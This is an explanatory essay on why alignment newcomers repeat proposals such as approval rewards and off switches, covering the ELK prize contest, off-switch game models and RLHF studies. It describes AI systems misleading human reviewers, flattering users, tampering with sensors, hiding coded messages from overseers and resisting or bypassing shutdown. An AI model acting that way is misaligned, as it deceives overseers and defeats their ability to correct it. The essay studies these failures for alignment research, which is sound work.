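# Why newcomers to alignment research repeat the same flawed proposals, and how research taste develops

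## The alignment problem and what researchers call taste

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Newcomers tend to propose the same few solutions, which experienced researchers tend to reject for the same few reasons. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has compiled a list of the ideas people think of first. Researchers often attribute the difference between newcomers and experienced researchers to "research taste", a feel for which ideas will work out. It is less clear what taste consists of, how people acquire it, and how far researchers should trust it when they reject an untested idea.

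### One proposal and one objection

In a typical exchange, a newcomer (someone in their first months or years of thinking about alignment, whatever their standing in another field) suggests rewarding an AI whenever people approve of its work. The newcomer reasons that training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so an AI that earns approval by doing good work should do more of it. A researcher answers that this teaches the AI to win approval, which it can do with good work or with work that only looks good. A reviewer who cannot tell the two apart will reward both equally.

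That exchange illustrates much of the field's basic vocabulary. The newcomer has made a proposal, a suggested way of making an advanced AI system safe. Approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The researcher has replied with a counterexample, a case in which people follow the proposal to the letter and the AI still behaves badly. The counterexample shows that nothing in the proposal rules out this failure, though it doesn't show how often approval training goes wrong.

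Proxies fail in very simple systems too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad recounts the case of an agent whose reward depended on how few un-watered tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Anyone watching would spot that failure, but failures are harder to spot when the proxy is a human verdict, because the system has learned to satisfy the same people who would have to notice them.

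Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this harder case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is an industrial version of the newcomer's proposal. Developers collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then train the main model to score well with the predictor. This involves three separate quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the predictor gives it a high score. Only the predictor's score drives the training. Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs (for the programs, two simple software tests replaced the predictor). They then asked 45 people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, approval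 rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The judges also misjudged programs more often, with their error rate rising from 31.3% to 45.7%. Because the judges had limited time, the experiment shows that approval can rise without quality when the review is too weak for the task, which is the situation the researcher in the exchange has in mind.

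Definitions of alignment differ slightly. Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". That definition includes a system that tries to do what you want but does it clumsily, and excludes one that is merely skilled at flattery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of a system's developers, its users or society. Under both definitions, alignment differs from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that people might still control an unaligned system with strong enough safety measures.

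The newcomer may then fall back on control and suggest an off switch, so that someone can shut the AI down if it turns out to be faking. The usual reply draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that an agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent is still running then. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival.

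How much this predicts is disputed. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines: that certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Christian Tarsney, who put the thesis into decision-theoretic form in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concluded that it holds some truth but may predict little, since one often cannot tell which of an agent's options carries more power without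 knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The newcomer who proposes an off switch therefore faces a serious objection, though a weaker one than the usual confident reply suggests.

### Why a bad idea may meet no refutation

Alignment researchers mostly cannot settle such an exchange by building and testing what was proposed, as most engineers could. The systems that worry them most would be far more capable than the people overseeing them, and those systems do not exist yet.

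*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, explains why smarter systems are harder to correct. When a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was bad, developers have ground truth, so they can find the fault, change the training and check again. This process fails when a system is smarter than its overseers, because its faults may be too subtle for anyone to catch. In November 2025 Hubinger judged that people could still check models directly. If he was right, any success of approval-based training up to that point is little evidence of whether it would work on systems smarter than their overseers.

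Caution also limits the experiments. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies that tested AI systems available up to mid-2025 for eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. None of the studies scored high on external validity, which is how well a finding carries over from the test to real deployment. The most realistic way to test whether an AI would escape is to give it a real chance to, and Uuk and colleagues add that high external validity may be unattainable for any responsible researcher studying the most dangerous properties.

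The newcomer's idea can therefore work on every system anyone has tried and still be wrong about the ones that matter. The researcher's objection is also hard to test, since it may describe a failure that would never occur, and no experiment will show that. Both sides have to argue from hypothetical cases, and the outcome depends heavily on how strict a standard they apply. Some researchers reason about the worst case and reject a proposal if they can describe one coherent way it could fail, however improbable. An engineer who needs a safeguard for next year's model might keep the same proposal as one layer among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends this kind of layering under the name "defence-in-depth", in which independent safeguards, each with known holes, together stop more than any of them would alone. A veteran who calls an idea flawed may mean that it fails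 as a complete solution or that it is no use at all, so it is worth asking which.

### Research taste

With so few decisive tests, researchers rely on judgment. In an influential definition from May 2025, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, described research taste as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher through every open-ended decision in a project. Choosing the problem is the most visible of these decisions, but throughout the project researchers also have to decide whether an odd result deserves a week of attention, which experiment would convince a sceptic and which would come out ambiguous, and what to leave out of the write-up. The *Research Taste* page on the forum LessWrong defines taste more narrowly, as the intuition that leads researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

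The broad definition makes taste somewhat less mysterious. Along with gut feeling, Nanda counts explicit knowledge of how the systems work, what others have tried, and which problems matter to the field. A newcomer can get some of that knowledge by reading. Gut feeling takes longer to develop, which Nanda explains by the length of feedback loops, meaning the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. The longer the loop, the more slowly judgment can improve. A small experiment may give an answer within hours, but it may take months or years to learn whether a research problem was a good choice. Nanda also observes that people generally become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good, which may be part of why newcomers defend their first proposals so hard.

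An episode at OpenAI shows how taste applies to something close to the newcomer's proposal. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the evaluations and trial, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

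The testers' unease was a judgment that no metric supported, and it was right. But this is only one case, and a selected one, because companies rarely publish a post-mortem when testers feel uneasy and the model turns out fine.

### Three explanations for the repeated proposals

The simplest explanation for why newcomers keep proposing ideas such as approval and off switches is that they have not heard the counterexamples. On this account, newcomers who hear the counterexample to an idea understand it and drop the idea for good. If this is the whole explanation, a good reading list would nearly end the repeated proposals.

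Another explanation is that newcomers hold misconceptions, wrong ideas that produce confident answers and tend to return after correction. Research on how students learn science distinguishes misconceptions from missing knowledge. In *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), Michelene Chi, a psychologist of learning, describes students who have no prior knowledge of a concept and learn by adding something new, and students whose knowledge is correct but incomplete and who learn by filling gaps. In a later chapter, *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (2013), she contrasts gap filling with the case of students whose naive ideas conflict with what the teacher is trying to teach. These students need conceptual change, which means reorganising the ideas they already have.

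In alignment, a misconception would look something like this. A newcomer concedes that one reviewer can be fooled and suggests a panel of reviewers. Told that a panel can be fooled too, they suggest a second AI that checks the first, and then asking the AI directly whether it is being honest. Each proposal answers the last objection as stated, but all of them still rely on a verdict that may not match the quality of the work. The newcomer still holds the intuition behind them, perhaps that something which keeps performing well must mean well.

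Good researchers also respond to a counterexample by patching the proposal and trying again, so persistence alone is weak evidence of a misconception. A clearer sign is that the patches keep missing the reason the proposal failed.

It is also possible that the idea is sound and the experts are wrong. One example is the proposal to have a second AI check the first. Using AI to help people oversee systems too complex for them to oversee unaided is a research programme called scalable oversight, and Hubinger lists it among the work he thinks the hard parts of alignment require. There is also some evidence for asking AI to do the alignment research, though that proposal may sound like a way of dodging the question. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten such failures in language models, using methods that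 outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The agents could measure those failures, so the result does not cover cases where nobody can tell good work from bad, but it is still much more than a sceptic would have predicted from the proposal alone.

Experienced researchers don't agree with one another very closely. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Even after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only the judgments the researchers reported holding strongly, the estimated rate of agreement was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a whole field can share a mistake.

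The three explanations can all be true at once, for different proposals or for different people making the same one. But they call for different responses: better introductions for missing knowledge, a different kind of teaching for a misconception, and someone to try the idea if it is sound.

### Kinds of evidence

No controlled study has followed newcomers to alignment as they learn, so the evidence has to come from several other sources. Contest entries and forum posts preserve proposals in people's own words, but they seldom record whether the author abandoned the idea after hearing the objection. Formal arguments show that a proposal can fail under stated assumptions, and experiments test whether similar failures occur in existing AI models, but neither explains why people find the proposal attractive. Surveys and interviews record what researchers believe at one moment without showing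 how they came to believe it.

The best-controlled evidence on how people learn comes from fields other than alignment. Psychologists have compared how novices and experts see the same problem, and education researchers have run classroom trials of different ways to correct a wrong idea. Both usually work with subjects such as physics, where the experimenter knows the right answer. Alignment researchers often have no known right answer to check against, which is why tests of expert judgment matter so much. If experts cannot reliably tell good proposals from bad, newcomers who learn to agree with them may not be improving. Training programmes provide the most direct accounts of people learning alignment research, but their participants volunteered, and there is seldom a comparison group.

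A claim that a proposal rests on a misconception would need most of the following support: the proposal recurs in varied forms among people who have already heard the objection; the objection holds up in argument, and preferably in a working model; and studies of learning give some reason to expect people to keep that kind of idea after being told it is wrong.

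## What newcomers propose: forum posts and 197 contest entries

In September 2022, John Wentworth published a list of newcomers' first ideas, sorted by background. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of training an AI to help align AI. The AI might interpret another model's inner workings, find problems in another AI's plans, or help design an aligned system. People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they turn up until none are left. People with a background in theory or older kinds of AI tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at the start,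 and learns about them by working with that person.

The 75% figure is Wentworth's impression of the people he had met, and he labelled the whole post subjective and tentative. He was also arguing against people who wanted funders to back almost everyone who wants to try alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope of a few big successes. He replied that this strategy needs bets that differ from one another, and that newcomers' ideas are mostly alike. His largest category is also very wide. It includes both building an AI that reads another model's internals and building one that criticises plans, which are separate research programmes, so two newcomers he counts together might agree on very little. Parts of the category also look better now, because AI agents have since done some useful alignment research.

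How first ideas vary with background may be more informative than the percentage. Wentworth says that machine-learning engineers propose training another model and theorists propose a theory of inference. If he is right, people are using the tools they already have, and the repeated proposals may not all come from a single intuition about minds. He also thought that newcomers' first ideas had improved since the late 2000s, when a widely read series of introductory essays appeared. That fits the view that some bad proposals come from missing knowledge and that reading removes them, though other repeated proposals seem to have replaced them.

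### Lists on introductory sites

*Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?*, a page on the introductory site AISafety.info, lists eight questions that begin with "why can't we just". The proposals are to tell the AI to be friendly, turn it off if it misbehaves, tell it to figure out what we want and do that, build it without a body, live in symbiosis with it, use a more powerful AI to control it, treat it like any other dangerous technology, or solve alignment by trial and error. At least three resemble items on Wentworth's list. Trial and error is his "iterate until the problems go away", telling the AI to figure out what we want is a loose version of inferring values, and using one AI to control another is close to using AI to align AI.

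The same page describes common ways for such proposals to fail. Some work only while people are smarter than the AI. Others make sense in everyday language but are too vague to build, and still others solve part of the problem but not its core.

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the non-profit 80,000 Hours for people considering a career in the field, gives quite different kinds of answers to several similar suggestions. One suggestion is to keep an advanced AI in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. The main reply is a fact about the industry that a newcomer may not know, which is that companies aren't doing this and let their systems search the internet, place orders and make travel plans. Another suggestion is that a truly intelligent AI would also be moral. The guide replies that understanding a morality differs from wanting to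 follow it, as a historian can understand how slave owners justified slavery without defending it. Someone who has always treated intelligence and goodness as a single quality may find that harder to take in. 80,000 Hours agrees with a third suggestion, that people should try to keep the option of pulling the plug, but says it is not sure how to do so.

These lists include suggestions that an editor thought common enough to answer, but they don't measure how common each one is. The organiser of the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, a forum discussion for beginners, even encouraged people to post questions they had heard from others and thought misguided. Editors probably also favour suggestions they already have an answer to, which would make newcomers' ideas look weaker than they are. A better record would include every idea that a large group of people submitted, good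 or bad, and one contest came close to that.

### The diamond in the vault

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had introduced the problem with a story about a vault.

An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for a person to follow, so the AI operates it. The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

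Some sequences lead to a video that seems to show the diamond in place when it is gone. The machinery might swap the diamond for a fake, for example, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The owner can't see the difference, but the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly unless its internal calculations somehow reflected the tampering that produced it. Christiano and his co-authors want to elicit this information about the tampering, which they call "latent knowledge".

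To find out what the predictor knows, developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and they hope it will keep answering truthfully when people can't tell.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot tell apart. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, and so reports what happened. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. Their answers to the question about the pedestal differ in only one situation:

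| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters get identical scores in training, so the scores give developers no reason to expect one over the other. If the people who label the training data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes. Rewarding approval has the same difficulty, but the reporter problem is specific enough for people to suggest exact remedies and for others to check them on paper.

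The contest ran as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposed a way of training the reporter, and the breaker then described a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder could argue that the situation made no sense, but if that failed, had to make another proposal. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample the organisers had published, even if they could defeat it with a new one. They offered $50,000 for a proposal that they had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break.

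### How far the entries converged

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) announced 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions from 197 proposals, worth $274,000 in all. No prize exceeded $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000. The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and they wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". They sorted the proposals into families, and the main ones covered about 90% of the entries.

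That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the announcement describes 16 families, some only briefly. The organisers also grouped proposals by the counterexample that defeats them, so two quite different ideas could end up in the same family. They did the sorting themselves and did not publish the number of entries in each family. The list of prize-winners gives some idea of how concentrated the better entries were. The announcement lists winners under six families, and 16 of the 29 listings, each for a person or a team, are for training the reporter to be useful to another AI.

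The contest must have caused some of the convergence. Entrants all had the same long document to work from, which already sketched several remedies and their flaws. In the rules, the organizers also warned that better training data alone would probably not solve the problem, and they asked for methods that look at the structure of the model.

The contest closed nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the entrants did not have it. LessWrong has since adopted a policy on AI-written text because it was receiving more posts that looked partly or wholly machine-written, and it bars first-time writers from submitting any. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax observes that false breakthroughs made with chatbots often share words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "emergent". This is one writer's impression of claims across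 many sciences, not a count. Still, two recent forum posts may resemble each other because their writers consulted similar chatbots, so the 2022 entries are a cleaner record of what people think of by themselves.

Some of those entries do fit Wentworth's description. Many proposed AI assistants to help people label difficult cases, which is the most common first idea he describes, applied to the vault. Others proposed adding cameras or making them harder to tamper with. Christiano and colleagues had discussed both ideas in the document that introduced the problem. They thought extra sensors were worth having but did not want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might get around those too. They also argued that even if AI assistants were honest and worked as intended, training them to explain everything the predictor had learned might take far more computing power than training the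 predictor. A developer with a realistic amount of computing power would then have a predictor that uses information nobody can explain to the people labelling the data.

So people made these proposals although the objections were already in print. A misconception could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The document is long and dense, and some entrants may never have reached the relevant pages. Others may have read the objection and disagreed, or thought they had found a version of the idea that avoids it. The announcement doesn't quote the entries, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation was most common.

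### Rewarding varied answers

One family of proposals relies on a difference between the two reporters that can be detected without knowing the truth. Two situations can produce the same video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has stolen it and faked the picture. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, because a person watching the video would, while the direct translator gives different answers. The direct translator's answers should therefore vary more across many situations. Entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

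The counterexample is a reporter whose answers vary by chance. Suppose a person who watched a certain video would put the probability of a fake diamond at 5%. The human simulator always answers "real". A randomising reporter answers "fake" in about one such case in twenty. It treats the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. It uses the seed to pick one complete version of events from those a person would consider possible, then answers every question as if that version were true. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, so it gets the reward, but whether it answers "fake" is unrelated to whether the diamond is fake.

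The randomising reporter also has to be simple and fast enough for training to find it, because training may favour such models. Under the contest rules, entrants had to consider cases in which imitating a person's reasoning takes much less computation than translating the predictor's state. Adding a random choice to the imitation takes little extra computation, so in those cases the randomising reporter is still simpler than the direct translator. The organisers had published this counterexample before the contest, and they gave the best proposals in the family honourable mentions.

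### Rewarding usefulness to a second AI

The largest group of prize-winning proposals tries to fix that fault. Random answers are varied but carry little usable information, so these proposals give the reporter's answers to a second AI with a task to do, and reward the reporter when the second AI succeeds. In the most common version, the second AI has to guess the predictor's internal state. In others, it has to predict what the sensors will show later or protect them from tampering. The approach is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power. In principle, the randomising reporter's answers also contain information about the predictor's state, because the reporter used that state as its seed, but extracting the information could be too slow to be practical.

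The counterexample is a code hidden in the wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, but a reporter can pass on one bit of information by choosing between them. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages. If training produces such a code, the second AI learns a lot about the predictor's state and the reporter gets its reward, but the person reading the answers still doesn't learn whether the diamond is there. The reporter can also hide messages in its answers to questions people are unsure about, since nobody will mark those answers wrong. The Alignment Research Center assumed that such channels would almost always exist, so proposals that a simple code could defeat received only an honourable mention.

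Many entrants anticipated this and added safeguards. Some removed the reporter's choice of wording, for example by restricting it to questions with only a few possible answers. Some also required all its answers to be mutually consistent, which stops it from inventing each uncertain answer separately. Under those rules, the reporter could send a message only by encoding it in a complete and coherent account of the world.

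The organisers replied with a harder counterexample. A coherent account can still contain details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and the reporter can use those for its code. Asking only relevant questions would exclude such details, but where tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The organisers admitted that such a code might take too much computation to work. They called the assumption that it would work a substantive further pessimistic assumption, and gave prizes to the proposals that needed it to be false.

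Rewarding usefulness improves on rewarding variety because it addresses the specific reason variety failed. Replacing one reviewer with a panel keeps the original weakness, whereas these entrants responded to the objection. Their proposal still resembles the approval scheme, though. One would expect honest answers to be both varied and useful, but for each feature the breaker found a dishonest reporter that shares it.

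### Experienced entrants

Experienced people also entered the contest, and their proposals fell into the same families, so the convergence is weak evidence that newcomers in particular share a few misleading intuitions. Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, whom Christiano and colleagues had thanked for discussions and comments on the original document, both submitted proposals in the useful-reporter family. So did Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who all worked on alignment at DeepMind and entered as a team. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000 in an early round, but he could not take the money because he sat on the center's board. The organisers had also already thought of most of the approaches that people sent them.

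Some newcomers did well. One award recipient mentioned, in a comment on the forum version of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, having been on LessWrong for about a month. That person may have known the subject from elsewhere, and the published results don't record each entrant's experience, so we can't tell whether newcomers converged more than veterans did or won less often. The results do establish that a shared idea need not be a beginner's idea. A narrow problem with a few natural approaches will lead people of very different experience to the same ideas.

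Some proposals were more distinctive. The largest prize of the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, the only person listed under a family of proposals that require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In the organisers' illustration, a thief repeats the same robbery, each time raising a screen in front of the camera a little faster, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The world barely changes from one robbery to the next, and neither do the direct translator's answers, but the human simulator's answers flip as soon as the screen is too fast to see. One could therefore penalise reporters for such flips. However, it is hard to define a small change in the world using only the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the state but greatly changes what it represents.

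Another family of proposals trains a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter would then need only a small adjustment to stay honest. The organisers compare this to an optimistic view, common among machine-learning researchers, that a system which learns honesty early in training will keep it because staying honest takes smaller updates than switching to dishonesty. Their counterexample is a predictor that at some point learns an entirely new way of representing the world. The direct translator would then need a whole new component, while the human simulator could cover the new cases more easily. Three individuals or teams won prizes for proposals in this family, which worked out a common intuition in enough detail to withstand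 every counterexample published by then.

### One failure is enough

The organisers judge proposals by the worst case, but they set conditions on what counts as a failure. The situation has to be logically consistent and physically possible. The reporter's answer has to be plainly wrong about a straightforward question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the predictor's internal state has to reflect the truth.

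Christiano and colleagues defend the standard partly because they fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They therefore want methods that work however capable the models become and whatever they learn. They also think the standard speeds up research, because people can try an idea on a very simple imagined case without waiting for an experiment. This shortens the feedback loop, and few other parts of alignment research have a shorter one.

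It also helps to ask how far a counterexample generalises before calling it far-fetched. A newcomer may object that no real system would send coded messages about the far side of the moon. The organisers chose that case because it is easy to describe, and it is also easy to avoid. But it illustrates a broader worry that any answer people can't check leaves room for a code.

On the other hand, the contest would treat a training method that produced an honest reporter nine times out of ten as a failure, even though it would be well worth having as one layer among several. It seems more natural to rank proposals by how much each reduces the chance of a disaster. And if every idea turns out to have some conceivable failure, researchers who drop each idea at its first failure will end up with many undeveloped ideas.

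The organisers concede much of this. When announcing the contest, the Alignment Research Center wrote that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues thought that even some of the simplest approaches remained largely unexplored and would probably have a role in a practical attempt at alignment. In the results, the organisers warned that failure to win a prize was not a consistent sign of an entry's value, and that they had made many fuzzy judgments under slightly inconsistent standards. One family of proposals compresses the predictor's state so that it can answer questions but no longer reveals what a person would believe. The organisers said it was unclear whether their counterexample to these proposals was computationally feasible.

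The strict standard is reasonable for people looking for a complete solution, but it is a poor way to tell a newcomer's mistake from an expert's best attempt, because the organisers had an objection to all 16 families of proposals, including those with entries from experienced researchers. The prizes were more informative, because an idea defeated by an already published counterexample earned at most an honourable mention, while one that forced the breaker to make a new, more pessimistic assumption about the world earned at least $5,000. Experienced researchers could give the same information by explaining what would have to be true for a newcomer's proposal to fail.

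## Formal arguments against four common proposals

Researchers have described fairly precisely what would have to be true for each of four common proposals to fail. They mostly use small mathematical models in which an idealised agent picks the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Real AI systems may not behave like these agents, but the models are simple enough to work through by hand and make it easier to see which assumptions a newcomer might dispute.

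### "Switch it off"

Ordinary machines don't resist being switched off, but as Bostrom argued, an AI pursuing a goal may have a reason to. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, 2026).

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a kind of robot that would let a human switch it off. Their robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure how much the human would value the action it is considering. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

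Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who never errs, the human allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a human who never errs, the robot does best by waiting whenever it sees some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad.

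People do err, though. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Refusing good actions then costs 6*e* on average and allowing bad ones costs 4*e*, so waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this has fallen to 2, and the robot may as well act. That threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and the same rule holds at other levels of confidence, as long as the possible gain and loss are the same size:

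| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 loses by waiting at any error rate above zero. Sometimes people would want the robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. But by the same calculation, a robot that is confident and wrong would also not wait.

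The threshold also depends on the stakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel. If she would like it, the booking is worth 45 to her on average, and if she wouldn't, she loses only 5, so cancelling a good booking is much worse than making a bad one. The assistant does better booking without asking if her answers mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time, compared with 10% in the table. Neth thinks this defeats much of the purpose of the game, which was attractive because designers would not have to write down exactly what people want. If deference depends on the robot's starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

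The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the robot faces a single decision, loses nothing by asking the human, and can learn what the human wants only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

The human in the game also understands the situation at least as well as the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it suits the old or the new version of an operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. They cannot share what they know, and the user can only allow the code or stop it. New code crashes the old system, while old code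 merely fails to delete the files on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, they average 1.75. Even though the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's aims, the assistant does better by sometimes acting without permission.

Programming mistakes cause a more serious problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward, which makes it count a loss to the human as a gain. In half of the cases with the error, the human loses 50 points. That averages to a loss of 2.5 points across all cases, more than the human can ever gain. The human can order a shutdown, but the robot has no incentive to obey, because it treats the order only as evidence about what the human wants and doesn't consider that its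 reward may be wrong. Carey found that hard-coding obedience to shutdown orders solves this, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

The best reply to critics of the off switch is that a request to stop is itself a warning. Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares about human preferences could act similarly, and an urgent request would also give it reason to think that carrying on might be catastrophic. Thorstad concludes that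 the argument for catastrophe needs a further premise, that AI systems will be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's faulty robot fits that premise, so much of the disagreement is about how likely people are to build such a system.

Several researchers have kept the off switch and changed the design around it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent can tamper with its reward, no single reward can make it accept correction in all the ways researchers want. The paper proposes several rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task. Conitzer explores giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The shutdown button would sit behind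 a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get past, so a less capable one would pursue its secondary goal of being useful.

### "Reward what people approve of"

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced or specified in advance. This makes their approval an attractive reward, but it causes problems when a system chooses its answers to win that approval.

Suppose that approval is the sum of quality and persuasiveness, which are independent and normally distributed. Quality is measured in standard deviations, with an average answer at 0. Someone who could see quality directly and picked the best of 100 answers would get a quality of about 2.5 on average. Picking the most approved answer instead gives about 1.8 if persuasiveness varies as much as quality, and about 0.8 if its standard deviation is three times as large. In that last case, the chosen answer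 is about 7 units more persuasive than average, so most of its approval comes from persuasiveness.

But the chosen answer is still better than average, and choosing from a million answers instead of 100 would raise its quality further, to about 1.5. This simple model supports the newcomer. Selecting by approval wastes much of the effort, but more selection always helps a little. Anyone who claims that selecting by approval will eventually make the answers worse has to add another assumption.

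Persuasiveness may have a heavy tail, meaning that a few values are far larger than the rest, as with personal wealth. Suppose that quality and persuasiveness vary equally, but one answer in 1,000 also contains a trick that wins readers over regardless of its quality. Suppose too that the tricks vary so much in strength that the answer with the strongest one always gets the most approval.

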